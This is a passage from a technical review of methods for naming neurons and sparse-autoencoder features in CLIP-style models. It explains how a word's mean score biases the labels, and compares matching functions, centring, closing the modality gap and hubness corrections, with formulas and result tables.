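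Each feature is named after the words that activate it most when passed through the text encoder. This is close to the nearest-word rule. If every word embedding has length 1, a word's activation of feature i equals its cosine with the i-th axis, so both methods would choose the same word. However, training has used this axis to compare images with text, whereas a decoder direction comes from a separate network that may never have processed a caption. The ranking can still favour some words unfairly, since a word that strongly activates many features would appear in many names.

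The sparse model loses little accuracy. It averaged 75.6% on six standard zero-shot classification tests, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP model trained on the same data, although it was slightly worse on ImageNet alone (77.1% against 78.0%). It was also somewhat worse at retrieval, ranking a correct caption first for 59.9% of MSCOCO images, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary model. The researchers suspect that the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several subjects.

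A measure called Clarity was used to compare the model's features with those of existing SAEs. It is the average cosine similarity, according to OpenAI's CLIP, between the images that activate the same feature. On ImageNet, an even sparser version of the model scored 0.559, and the better of two published SAEs scored 0.521. The baseline for the whole dataset was 0.485, so the high absolute values mostly reflect anisotropy. The sparse model's gain over that baseline was about twice the SAE's. Clarity compares images only with other images, so it can show that a feature is consistent but not that its name is right.

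The method also requires training a new model from scratch. It can name that model's features, but anyone who wants to know what an existing CLIP model has learned still has to name directions that its training never tied to individual words.

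## Do labels based on many images avoid the problem?

Labels based on many images avoid the problem only if the method compares each word's scores across images. A word that scores highly for every image then gains little, because its scores don't rise and fall with the activations of the neuron or feature. If the method instead averages the embeddings of the top images and picks the nearest word, a word that scores highly for every image keeps its advantage. The tests of CLIP-Dissect, MICLIP and steering below are direct evidence about naming, while the evidence in the dispute over image–image similarity comes from retrieval and classification.

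### A table of scores and a list of activations

CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) compares a neuron's activations on the probe images with each word's CLIP scores on the same images. The scores are dot products, arranged in a table with a row for each image and a column for each word. A neuron in an image network often responds at many positions in an image, so the method averages over positions to get one activation per image. It then chooses the word whose column best matches these activations.

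A word that scores highly on every probe image has high numbers throughout its column, and therefore a high mean score. Whether this makes the word more likely to be chosen as a label depends on how the method defines a match.

### Cosine, correlation and rank

One option is the cosine between the column and the list of activations. If the column has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the activations have mean q̄ and standard deviation s, and the correlation between them is r, then

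cosine = (μq̄ + rσs) / ( √(μ² + σ²) × √(q̄² + s²) )

Only r measures how closely a word's scores follow the neuron's activations. The standard deviation of CLIP scores is usually much smaller than their mean, so every column is nearly constant and the term with r is small. Suppose the activations have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The column for "dog" has a mean of 0.20, a standard deviation of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.5 with the activations. The column for "Tuesday" has a mean of 0.10, the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.3. The cosines are 0.489 for "dog" and 0.491 for "Tuesday", so the neuron gets the wrong label. "Tuesday" scores higher here because its mean is lower, which makes the same variation larger relative to the mean.

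Using the correlation itself would avoid this:

r = average of (Pᵢ − μ)(qᵢ − q̄) / (σs)

Here Pᵢ is the word's score for image i and qᵢ is the neuron's activation for that image. Adding 0.06 to all of the word's scores, or doubling them, leaves r unchanged. When a word's scores hardly vary, dividing by σ can make small random differences count as much as real ones.

Oikarinen and Weng did not test correlation, but the mean and scale of a word's column don't affect their "rank reorder" function either. The function rearranges the activations to match the order of the images by similarity to the word, then measures how far the rearranged list is from the original. It therefore uses only the order of the images within the column.

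### Subtracting a word's general probability

The other two functions come from pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more probable a word is for a neuron's images than in general. For an image x, CLIP's scores become probabilities over the vocabulary:

p(t|x) = exp(a x·t) / Σᵤ exp(a x·u)

The sum runs over all words u, and a sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best matches. Weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI) then scores a word t by

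log p(t|B) − λ log p(t)

where B is the set of images that most activate the neuron, p(t|B) is the product of the word's probabilities for those images, and λ is a weight.

With n images in B and a mean embedding x̄, the first part is

log p(t|B) = a n (x̄·t) − a constant that is the same for every word

So the first part alone ranks words the same way as averaging the top images and taking dot products, and a word's mean score counts in full. The correction comes from p(t), which Oikarinen and Weng estimate by averaging p(t|B) over all neurons in the layer. If a word scores c higher for every image, both logarithms rise by almost exactly anc, so the word's net advantage is (1 − λ)anc. This is zero when λ is 1, but they set λ to 0.6 for WPMI, which leaves 40% of the advantage.

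Soft WPMI replaces the fixed set B with graded membership. The most activating image belongs to the set with a probability w of 0.998, the 100th with a probability of 0.97, and images further down with a probability of zero. The first part of the score becomes

Σ log(1 − w + w p(t|x))

and λ is 1. With this version the cancellation is only approximate. In a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a typical p(t|x) is 0.00005, far below 1 − w. The score is then roughly a weighted sum of the word's probabilities for the neuron's own images, minus the average of that sum over the layer. A word that is equally probable for every neuron's images gets about zero, however high its mean score. But if its probability does vary, a high mean score magnifies the difference. At their setting of a = 10, an extra 0.06 on every image multiplies the difference by about 1.8. That would not have rescued "Tuesday" in the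 earlier example, because the image-specific part of "dog" was more than twice as large. "Dog" would win, though by a smaller ratio than the image-specific parts suggest.

The subtraction also penalises words that are common because they are often correct. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, found over a hundred neurons related to dogs in an ImageNet classifier. "Dog" is often the right word for them, so its general probability is high and soft WPMI will tend to give them a rarer word, such as the name of a breed. A neuron's label can therefore depend on which other neurons the researcher analyses with it.

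### How the matching functions compare

Oikarinen and Weng compared the four functions on the output neurons of their ImageNet classifier. Accuracy is the share of neurons given exactly the right name from a vocabulary of the 1,000 class names. The last column gives a language-model score for how close the labels are to the class names when they are chosen from the 20,000-word vocabulary. The averages cover four sets of probe images.

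| Matching function | Accuracy, ImageNet probe images | Average accuracy | Average closeness, 20,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 15.9% | 10.4% | 0.26 |
| Rank reorder | 89.8% | 68.4% | 0.43 |
| WPMI | 87.0% | 61.2% | 0.45 |
| Soft WPMI | 95.0% | 76.8% | 0.45 |

The three functions that remove all or part of a word's general advantage do far better than cosine. However, they also concentrate on the images that activate the neuron most, and Oikarinen and Weng attribute cosine's failure to the weight it gives all the other images. Testing correlation over all the images would have distinguished between the two explanations. Soft WPMI's lead over the other functions is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers chose at least the WPMI settings by how well they worked on output neurons of this same network.

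Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of probe images. With CIFAR100, which includes no dogs or birds, the accuracy of soft WPMI fell to 46.2%. The method still named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Small differences between a word's scores can therefore be informative even when no image shows what the word names. As a result, a correct label may look wrong to someone who checks it against the probe images.

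### Averaging the top images keeps the mean

SemanticLens, unlike CLIP-Dissect, gives each neuron a vector in CLIP's space. To compute it, Dreyer and colleagues take the images that activate the neuron most, crop them to the part that matters for the activation, and average the crops' CLIP embeddings. They found that 30 images were enough for a stable average on ImageNet. The label is the word with the highest cosine similarity to this average.

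Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to single pictures, such as their backgrounds. It does not remove the mean image embedding m, which every picture shares. If d̄ is the average of the parts specific to each image, the score of a word is proportional to

m·t + d̄·t

and the first term is still the word's mean score. For a neuron whose top images have nothing in common, averaging even makes matters worse. The image-specific parts then point in unrelated directions, and averaging 30 of them shrinks their typical length to about 1/√30, or 18%, of what it was. The mean score keeps its full size and decides most of the ranking. Such a neuron will tend to get a word that scores highly for almost every image, when it should get no label at all.

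Dreyer and colleagues subtract a baseline, the similarity between the neuron's vector and an empty text. When they search for the neuron that best fits a given word, the baseline differs between neurons and can change which one comes first. When they label a neuron, it is the same for every word:

score(t) = cos(t, neuron) − cos(empty text, neuron)

The subtraction cannot change which word scores highest, but it sets a threshold, because a neuron gets no label if no word scores higher than the empty text. They report that the subtraction makes labels more faithful, but by this formula, any such gain would have to come from withholding labels.

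The threshold turned out to be useful for finding concepts missing from the list of expected ones. Some neurons relevant to the class "ox" matched no word better than the empty text. Manual inspection of these neurons found one for Indian people, one for palm trees and one for watermarks, all of which accompany oxen in the training photographs.

### Learning the neuron's position

*MICLIP* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) obtains a vector for each neuron without averaging images. It trains a linear map from a layer's activations into CLIP's space, using a contrastive loss with two terms. The first matches the activations for an image with CLIP's embedding of that image, and the second matches them with the text embedding of the class that the network predicted. The map then converts a single neuron, or an SAE feature's decoder direction, into a vector in CLIP's space, and the word whose embedding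 has the highest cosine similarity to that vector becomes the label.

The method does not subtract a baseline, so a word's general advantage can still affect the ranking. Training limits this advantage somewhat for class names, because the loss penalises a name that scores highly for everything, but the other words in a large vocabulary never appear in this training.

MICLIP gave the right class name for every output neuron of an ImageNet classifier, compared with 95.6% for CLIP-Dissect. This test favours MICLIP because the map was trained on the network's own predictions of those classes. When the labels came from 20,000 common words, their average closeness to the class name was 0.58 for MICLIP and 0.53 for CLIP-Dissect. In a vision transformer, the figures were 0.58 and 0.44. Shi and colleagues also used each method to pick the five neurons in an inner layer closest to each class name,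 then set their activations to zero. In one network, accuracy on the class fell by 17.2 points with MICLIP's choices and 12.3 with CLIP-Dissect's. In the vision transformer it fell by only 0.04 points with either, so the vectors identify influential neurons in some networks but not others.

### Naming by steering

Another approach avoids the word list altogether. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, work with vision-language models, in which an image encoder passes its output to a language model that can answer questions about a picture. They give the model a blank white image and add a feature's decoder direction d to the encoder's activations h at every position:

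h → h + αd

where α sets the strength. They then ask the language model what it sees, and its answer is the description. Unlike the nearest-word rule, this also works for features from inner layers. No word has a cosine score, so no word has a mean score that could favour it. The language model could still have favourite answers, but random vectors of the same length and randomly chosen other features gave much worse descriptions, so the answers do depend on the feature.

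Ferrando and colleagues compared steering with the usual method, which shows the language model the five images that most activate the feature, and with a combination of both. They tested features from the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3. Overlap measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the image region that matches the description coincides with the region where the feature is active. The AUC is the probability that a picture generated from the description activates the feature more than a random photograph does. In the results below, the methods that use the top five images masked the parts of each image where the feature was inactive.

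| Source of description | Overlap, Gemma 3 | AUC, Gemma 3 | Overlap, InternVL3 | AUC, InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.220 | 0.655 |
| Top images | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.224 | 0.768 |
| Top images with steering | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.228 | 0.823 |

Steering alone matched or nearly matched top images on overlap but did clearly worse on AUC. Combining the two methods gave the best results on both measures. Steering also improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, with the image encoder unchanged.

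Steering seems to help most when a feature's images share something that the feature does not represent. For one feature, the top images produced "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of dense branches with berries. Of the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in overlap, 125 in InternVL3 had a background description from steering but an animal description from top images with the active region highlighted. With the mask instead of the highlighting, the count fell to 19, so much of the error came from letting the language model see the animal. These features are not a random sample, and the count takes the steering description as the reference, so it does not give a general error rate for top images.

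### Showing images instead of words

Another option is to show people example images instead of words. Choosing the images that activate a neuron most doesn't involve CLIP, but finding the images nearest to a vector or grouping similar examples with software relies on CLIP's image–image similarity. Researchers disagree about how good that similarity is.

*Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues, 2025) argues that CLIP similarity is a poor measure of how alike two images are because CLIP's loss never compares two images directly. Two photographs whose embeddings are at the same angle from the text "cat" can be anywhere from zero to twice that angle apart.

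To test this, they converted each query image into a text embedding. They kept both encoders fixed and adjusted an artificial word v in "a photo of v" until the phrase's embedding was close to the image's. Searching for similar images with this text embedding worked better than searching with the image embedding, even though the conversion added no new information about the image. Over 15 datasets, mean average precision, which rewards placing relevant images near the top, rose from 39.2 to 41.2 out of 100 for a smaller CLIP model and from 52.0 to 55.3 for a larger one. But using the same text embeddings for zero-shot classification, which replaced an image–text comparison with a text–text one, lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 61.9% to 56.4%.

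The benefit almost vanished in SLIP, a CLIP-style model whose loss also compares images with one another. It also vanished after the researchers fine-tuned CLIP at a temperature of 1, which closed the modality gap. The second result is weak evidence because the fine-tuning made image search much worse overall.

Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that one text leaves an image's position open but many texts do not. In 512 dimensions, an image's dot products with 512 linearly independent text embeddings determine its embedding completely. If T is the matrix of those text embeddings and s is the list of dot products, then

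x = T⁻¹s

The similarities between images thus follow from the images' similarities to texts, so they are not arbitrary. They may still not be good, because the contrastive loss does not prescribe exact values for s.

Their experiments suggest that image-to-image searches score poorly because the task is ambiguous. On a simple set of cat and dog photographs, CLIP scored 87.1 when searching with an image and 99.3 when searching with text. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which are trained on images alone, scored even lower than CLIP when searching with an image, at 81.8 and 84.3. Photographs of a cat and a dog on the same sofa look alike, and a query photograph doesn't show that only the animal matters.

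If so, keeping only the directions that distinguish kinds of objects should help. Herzog and Wang embedded "a photo of" followed by each ImageNet class name, found the principal directions of these text embeddings, and projected the image embeddings onto the leading half of those directions. The table gives mean average precision over 13 datasets.

| Model | Loss compares images? | Original | Converted to text | Projected |
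|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | No | 41.6 | 42.9 | 49.0 |
| CLIP, larger | No | 53.7 | 57.0 | 61.3 |
| SigLIP | No | 57.2 | 60.0 | 62.8 |
| SLIP | Yes | 35.6 | 35.7 | 39.4 |
| SigLIP2 | Yes | 58.6 | not tested | 64.4 |

Projection outperformed conversion to text in almost every case, although it still compares images with images. It also helped SigLIP and SigLIP2 about equally, which would be surprising if it corrected a fault that only SigLIP's training causes. The researchers think conversion to text helps because it reduces the picture to something like a single word.

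The SLIP result fits this explanation less well. If conversion helps by isolating the main object, it should help SLIP too, as projection does, but it added only 0.1. This isn't decisive, because SLIP is a weaker model and differs from CLIP in other ways. Herzog and Wang also acknowledge that their experiments don't strictly disprove the hypothesis.

The ambiguity affects the choice of example images whichever side is right. The images nearest to a vector may share an object, a setting or a style, and projection favours objects. Projection lowered the score by 2.3 points when driving scenes were matched by weather and by 1.0 point when they were matched by time of day. If a feature responds to rain or darkness, projection could therefore remove the directions that its example images need to show.

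## Does centring the embeddings or closing the gap give better rankings?

Centring each modality sometimes gives better rankings, while closing the gap by moving image and text embeddings towards each other can make rankings much worse. Both methods bring the mean image and mean text embeddings to the same point, but they change the mean scores of words in different ways. Nearly all the measurements below come from classification and retrieval, though one comparison concerns lists of words for images. No study below named the same neurons or features with and without a correction and then checked which names were right.

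### Four ways to remove the gap

Sharma and Saxena distinguish four operations that are often all called gap removal. The first three use v, the leading principal direction of the pooled embeddings, which accounts for most of the gap.

1. **Subtract a fixed offset.** Each image loses av and each text loses bv, where a and b are the average coordinates of images and texts along v. Every embedding keeps its own deviation from that average.
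2. **Project the direction out.** An embedding z becomes z − (z·v)v, so it loses its whole coordinate along v, including the deviation.
3. **Project and rescale.** After the projection, each embedding is divided by its remaining length, √(1 − (z·v)²), which makes it a vector of length 1 again.
4. **Centre fully.** Each embedding loses the mean of its own modality in all directions, and is then rescaled to length 1.

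When many words are ranked by their similarity to one image, the first two operations give almost the same order. With the score split into S⊥ + A + B + C + D, the first operation ranks them by S⊥ + D and the second by S⊥ alone. D is the product of two deviations that are usually small, so it rarely changes the order much.

The third operation ranks words by S⊥ divided by each word's remaining length. The farther out a word lies along v, the less length it has left and the more the division raises its score. This can matter because S⊥ is large even for unrelated pairs. The average cosines that Liang and colleagues measured in CLIP imply a value of about 0.32. The division raises this to 0.35 for a typical text, whose coordinate along v is −0.43, and to 0.37 for a text at −0.50. The second text gains on the first whatever the image shows.

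### Centring subtracts the mean score

Full centring has a simple effect on a ranking of words. With m for the mean image embedding and w for the mean word embedding, the dot product before rescaling is

(x − m)·(t − w) = x·t − m·t − x·w + m·w

For one image, only the first two terms differ between words, so the order depends on each word's score minus its mean score.

Rescaling then divides each word's result by the length of its centred embedding:

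‖t − w‖ = √(1 + ‖w‖² − 2w·t)

Words close to the average word have the shortest centred embeddings, so dividing by length enlarges their scores most. The made-up numbers below add a general word, "animal", to the earlier example of a dog photograph. They are calculated as if the average word got exactly its mean score on this photograph, and they leave out the image's own length, which is the same for all words.

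| | Raw score | Score minus mean score | Length of t − w | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| "Tuesday" | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| "animal" | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

"Tuesday" comes first on the raw scores, "dog" after the subtraction and "animal" after the rescaling. The rescaling makes "animal" more likely to rank at either end, because the division enlarges its negative centred scores as well as its positive ones. It does not favour the word on every image, since those scores still average zero over the reference images. Centring the images but not the words applies the subtraction without the rescaling.

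Centring is harder for a decoder direction than for an image embedding. An image embedding contains m exactly once, so we subtract m once, but a decoder direction may contain any amount of it. If the direction is km + e, where e is what distinguishes the feature, the correction for a word should be k(m·t), and k can differ from feature to feature. Training the SAE on centred embeddings, as Zaigrajew and colleagues did, removes m before the SAE learns any directions, so k doesn't have to be estimated.

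### The four operations compared

Sharma and Saxena tested all four on frozen CLIP and SigLIP models, again estimating v and the means on one half of each dataset and applying them to the other. Classification covered 15 combinations of model and dataset, and each kind of retrieval covered 16 configurations. Ordinary retrieval ranks only texts for an image or only images for a text, while mixed lists contain both. The table gives the average changes, in percentage points for accuracy and on a scale from 0 to 1 for both kinds of retrieval.

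| Operation | Classification accuracy | Ordinary retrieval | Mixed lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a fixed offset | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Project out | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Project and rescale | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Centre fully | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

The first two results nearly match, as expected from the algebra. Adding rescaling to the projection more than quadruples the loss in classification.

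In ordinary retrieval, Sharma and Saxena recovered most of the recall lost to rescaling by dividing the score by N^(1−γ) instead of N, where N is a candidate's remaining length. Average recall had fallen from 0.851 to 0.707, and this change brought it back to 0.844. They calculated γ from the average coordinates of images and texts along v and the average similarity of matching pairs after projection. Their formula always gives a γ above 1, so the score is multiplied by a power of N instead of being divided by N. Expanding the score for small deviations shows that this factor approximately restores the term B, the candidate-dependent part of the gap that the projection had deleted, so the gap regains much of its influence on the ranking.

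Full centring helps classification, but removing only the offset along v hurts it. A possible reason is that a word's mean score has one part along v and another in the remaining directions, and the two may partly cancel. Suppose these parts are −0.20 and 0.38 for one word and −0.16 and 0.34 for another. Both words have a mean score of 0.18, so neither has an advantage. Removing only the part along v leaves 0.38 and 0.34, so the first word now has an advantage of 0.04 on every image. Full centring removes both parts, so it creates no such advantage. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it.

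The average gain of 2.47 points may also depend heavily on the choice of datasets. Sato and colleagues centred the embeddings of an OpenAI CLIP model on ten datasets, and the change in accuracy ranged from −4.2 points on a set of flower photographs to +4.1 on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. With the prompt "a photo of a" instead of "a satellite photo of a", centring raised accuracy on EuroSAT by 15.3 points. EuroSAT is also one of the five datasets that Sharma and Saxena used, so a gain of that size on it would alone raise their average by about 3 points.

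The flower result might reflect base rates, because that dataset has unequal class sizes and centring also lowers mean scores that common classes deserve.

Full centring also made ordinary retrieval slightly worse. To test how well their account applies to other models, Sharma and Saxena predicted the results for a CLIP-style model with a different image encoder before testing it. They correctly predicted the direction of 10 of the 12 changes, but the full order of the operations in only one of three tasks.

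### Centring in SpLiCE

SpLiCE, the word-list method of Bhalla and colleagues, has a more basic need for centring because its weights on words cannot be negative. If the words all lie in one narrow cone, any sum with non-negative weights also lies in that cone, not in the separate cone of the images. In their CLIP-style model, the average cosine on MSCOCO was about 0.3 between two images or two captions and about zero between an image and a caption.

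Their recipe has four steps:

1. Subtract the mean of the MSCOCO training images from the image embedding and rescale it to length 1.
2. Subtract the mean of the 15,000 vocabulary entries from each entry and rescale it.
3. Find non-negative weights that make the weighted sum of entries close to the image, with a penalty on the total weight to keep the list short.
4. To get an ordinary CLIP embedding back, rescale the weighted sum, add the image mean and rescale again.

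After centring, the average similarity was about zero within each modality and between them. Centring almost guarantees this, because vectors with a mean of zero have an average dot product of zero. The result shows that centring removed the cones, but not that it brought images closer to the right words.

An ablation test, in which the researchers removed one part of SpLiCE at a time, gives better evidence. Leaving out centring worsened all three of their measures: zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR100, the similarity between the rebuilt and original embeddings, and how well the word lists agreed with human captions on MSCOCO. To measure that agreement, they removed common words such as "the" from each caption, embedded the rest with CLIP, and computed the Hausdorff distance between the caption words and the words SpLiCE had chosen. This is the largest distance from any word in either list to its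 closest match in the other, so a single stray word can determine the result.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing names before and after a correction, and it supports centring for word lists. How much centring helps naming is still unclear. Without it, SpLiCE cannot rebuild the images properly, so its lists may get worse even if no word has an unfair advantage. The comparison also uses CLIP's own text encoder to measure how close words are. In a user study by Bhalla and colleagues, people found SpLiCE's words more relevant to the pictures than those of two other methods, but the study did not include SpLiCE without centring.

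They also ran SpLiCE on the mean image. Its words were "closeup", "flickr" and "posed" with the original vocabulary embeddings, and "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post" with the centred ones. Most of these describe web photographs in general, so subtracting the mean image should mainly lower the scores of such words. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that centring removes information about the modality and not about what distinguishes one image from another. That is probably a little too strong, because "closeup" and "posed" describe only some photographs. Such words can still appear after centring, but only for images where they score above their mean.

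Centring also changed the similarities between words. The average cosine for 71 pairs of opposites fell from 0.72 to 0.14, so much of their apparent similarity came from a component that all the word embeddings share. The cosine between a word and the same word preceded by "not" fell only from 0.87 to 0.61, so negation has little effect on the embedding even after centring.

### Moving the two sets together

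Sato and colleagues tested the simplest way to close the gap, which is to shift each side towards the other by α times the gap vector Δ. They varied α in steps of 0.05 from −0.5, which widens the gap, to 0.5, where the two means coincide before rescaling. The gap shrank steadily as α rose, but accuracy peaked near α = 0.1 and then fell. At α = 0.5, average accuracy over ten classification datasets was 15.1 points lower than the original model's. A larger CLIP model lost 10.5 points on average and 22.0 on ImageNet.

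The shift favours some classes over others in proportion to a bias term, bias(t) = −Δ·t. In all ten datasets, classes with a larger bias tended to receive more predictions in total at α = 0.5, with rank correlations from 0.57 to 0.89 (mean 0.743). They also tended to receive more of the images that the original model had classified correctly and the shifted model got wrong (mean correlation 0.778).

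To compute the Gini coefficient, their measure of concentration, they sorted the C classes from the fewest predictions to the most:

G = 2 Σᵣ r·nᵣ / (C Σᵣ nᵣ) − (C + 1)/C

Here nᵣ is the number of predictions for the class in position r. With 100 images and four classes, G is 0.45 if three classes receive 10 predictions each and the fourth receives 70, and 0.75 if one class receives all 100. Within every dataset, the shifts that produced a higher G tended to produce lower accuracy, with a mean rank correlation of −0.92.

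Individual predictions follow the same pattern. At the best α for each dataset, predictions for 3,487 images in total went from wrong to right and 1,556 from right to wrong. At the worst α, 5,238 went from wrong to right and 33,804 from right to wrong.

Subtracting α·bias(t) from each class's score undid part of the damage, and adding to the bias could increase it. This supports the researchers' explanation but does not give a better ranking than the original. Without the rescaling, subtracting the whole bias would restore the order the classes had before the shift.

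Their formula has a further consequence, which they do not draw out. Since Δ = m − w, the bias can be written as

bias(t) = w·t − m·t

The shift therefore subtracts part of a word's mean score, as centring does, but it also adds the same fraction of the word's similarity to the average word. Suppose "dog" has a mean score of 0.18 and a similarity of 0.45 to the average word, while "thing" has 0.20 and 0.65. At α = 0.5, the score for "dog" rises by 0.135 and the score for "thing" rises by 0.225. The more general word, "thing", gains 0.09 on "dog", which is more than the leads that decided the earlier examples.

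The modality gap separates the mean image from the mean text. The shift moves the mean image towards the mean text, so words near the centre of the vocabulary end up near the centre of the images. Rescaling adds to the effect because the words that the bias favours also have the shortest vectors after the shift, and dividing by a smaller length increases a positive score. Full centring instead moves both means to the origin, so the images' centre has no direction for a word to be close to. Sato and colleagues tested the bias as a whole and did not measure how much of it comes from closeness to the text mean.

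Centring the embeddings after the shift reduced the average variation in accuracy within a dataset, over the full range of α, from 18.5 points to 0.2. This is almost guaranteed by the arithmetic, because subtracting the images' mean removes any vector that was added to all of them. The small variation that remains comes from rescaling the embeddings between the two steps.

When the researchers replaced the single prompt for each CIFAR100 class with five descriptions written by a language model, accuracy still fell at α = 0.5 and the Gini coefficient still roughly doubled. A vocabulary of descriptive phrases would probably be vulnerable to the same shift, although they tested such descriptions on only one dataset.

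### Training models with a smaller gap

Retraining can rearrange individual embeddings as well as move the means, so it doesn't necessarily have the same side effects. *Mitigate the Gap* (Eslami and de Melo, 2024) introduces AlignCLIP, which changes CLIP in two ways. The image and text encoders share most of their weights, and the loss includes an extra term that pushes the embeddings of different images apart. This term gives less weight to pairs of images with similar captions, as measured by a separate language model, to avoid separating pictures of similar scenes.

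Eslami and de Melo trained three models on the same 12 million image-caption pairs: an ordinary CLIP, a version of AlignCLIP with only the shared encoder, and the full AlignCLIP. The table shows each model's average cosine for matching pairs on MSCOCO, which rises as the gap narrows, and its zero-shot accuracy on three datasets.

| Model | Cosine of matching pairs | ImageNet | CIFAR100 | CIFAR10 |
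|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.47 | 31.4% | 28.1% | 61.5% |
| Shared encoder only | 0.62 | 32.1% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
| AlignCLIP | 0.67 | 32.8% | 36.5% | 69.3% |

Sharing the encoder accounts for most of the rise in the cosine but lowered accuracy on both CIFAR datasets. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came with the term that separates images. The rankings may therefore have improved more because the images were spread out than because they were brought closer to the texts.

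CLIPRefine trains a finished CLIP model further. Sato and colleagues compared its successive versions with the original model and found that it reduced the gap without much change in how concentrated the predictions were. In the best version for each dataset, 6,430 images in total went from wrong to right, but 3,547 went from right to wrong. Within nine of the ten datasets, the versions with more concentrated predictions tended to be less accurate. For CLIPRefine this is only a correlation, because further training changes the encoders in many ways at once.

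*Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues, 2026) adds two terms to the usual contrastive loss. One pulls each image and its caption together, and the other pushes the midpoints of different pairs apart so that the embeddings do not collapse into one place. On MSCOCO, this almost eliminated the gap. The distance between the image and text means was 0.03, compared with 0.47 for standard training, and the average cosine of matching pairs rose from 0.34 to 0.77. However, the share of searches in which the right item came first fell from 74.6% to 70.3%.

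The clear benefit was in clustering images and captions by subject, where agreement with the true categories rose from 13.0 to 23.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Grassucci and colleagues argue that clustering depends on absolute distances, which a gap inflates, while retrieval depends only on rank order, which a constant gap doesn't change. Naming also depends only on rank order, so the gain in clustering is little reason to expect better labels.

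Their evidence that the gap is constant is weaker than it looks. On MSCOCO, the cosines of matching pairs have a variance of 0.005, which they describe as nearly zero. But that is a standard deviation of 0.07, and smaller differences can decide which word comes first. Some of the variation must come from how well each caption fits its image, so the variance does not measure the gap's effect on words and cannot show that the effect is negligible.

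Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, leave the encoders unchanged and train a small network on top of them. The network outputs non-negative numbers that add up to 1, like probabilities, and the method compares two outputs using the sum of their absolute differences instead of their cosine. With a linear network on MSCOCO, this reduced the distance between the means from 0.647 to 0.021, but the score for ranking captions by image, on a scale from 0 to 1, also fell, from 0.644 to 0.593.

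Gupta and colleagues describe retrieval as matching or exceeding that of standard models, and several of their audio results support this. For images and text, though, the constrained version scored between 0.002 and 0.051 lower than its cosine counterpart in all 12 comparisons (three kinds of network, two datasets and both directions of search). The gap also shrank less than the raw distance suggests, because distances between the constrained networks' outputs tend to be short. When the researchers measured the gap as the distance between the means divided by the spread of the embeddings, the linear network's gap on MSCOCO fell by 35%, from 0.732 to 0.475, while the raw distance fell by 97%.

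A retrained model is useful for only some kinds of naming. CLIP-Dissect names neurons in another network, so AlignCLIP could replace CLIP as the scoring model without changing the neurons. But the features of an SAE trained on CLIP describe CLIP's own embeddings, not the retrained model's, so the researcher would have to train another SAE and name a different set of features.

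## Do hubness corrections remove over-used words?

Hubness corrections reduce the dominance of a few items in rankings, and in retrieval they usually bring more right answers to the top. However, they lower the score of a word that scores high on many images, whether or not the word is right for those images. Most of the measurements below come from image, video and caption retrieval, and one set comes from zero-shot classification. None of the three studies that made them named neurons or features, though other studies may have.

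### Comparing a word with its own scores elsewhere

A hub word scores highly for unusually many images, so its high score on one image is weak evidence that it fits that image. The corrections therefore compare the word's score on the image to be named with its scores on a bank, a fixed collection of reference images. Scoring 20,000 words against 5,000 bank images takes 100 million dot products, but this is done only once. Afterwards, most methods need only one or two stored numbers per word.

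Let s be a word's score on the image to be named, and let p₁ to p_N be its scores on the N bank images, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Per-word standardisation replaces s with

z = (s − μ) / σ

Subtracting μ alone ranks the words in the same order as centring the images on the bank's mean without rescaling the words. Dividing by σ then expresses the difference in units of the word's usual variation.

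The inverted softmax instead computes

exp(s/τ) / Σᵢ exp(pᵢ/τ)

where τ is a temperature. An ordinary softmax would divide by a sum over words, whereas this one divides by a sum over images. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, rewrite it as a penalty. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by τ leaves the order of the words unchanged and gives

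s − τ log Σᵢ exp(pᵢ/τ)

The third formula is cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS):

2s − r(t) − r(x)

r(t) is the average of the word's K highest scores in the bank, and r(x) is the average of the image's K highest scores over all words. For a given image, r(x) is the same for every word, so the order of the words depends only on 2s − r(t). If a word scores c higher on every image, 2s rises by 2c and r(t) rises by c, so the difference still rises by c. CSLS therefore removes only half of a word's general advantage, while the other two formulas remove all of it.

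*Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues, 2021) brought the inverted softmax, CSLS and an older method, globally-corrected retrieval, into one framework. For each word, globally-corrected retrieval ranks the new image among the bank images. It then chooses the word for which the new image ranks best, breaking ties by the raw score.

### From the mean to the maximum

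The inverted softmax has a temperature that determines which feature of the bank scores it subtracts. Adding τ log N, which is the same for every word, turns the penalty into

L(τ) = τ log [ (1/N) Σᵢ exp(pᵢ/τ) ]

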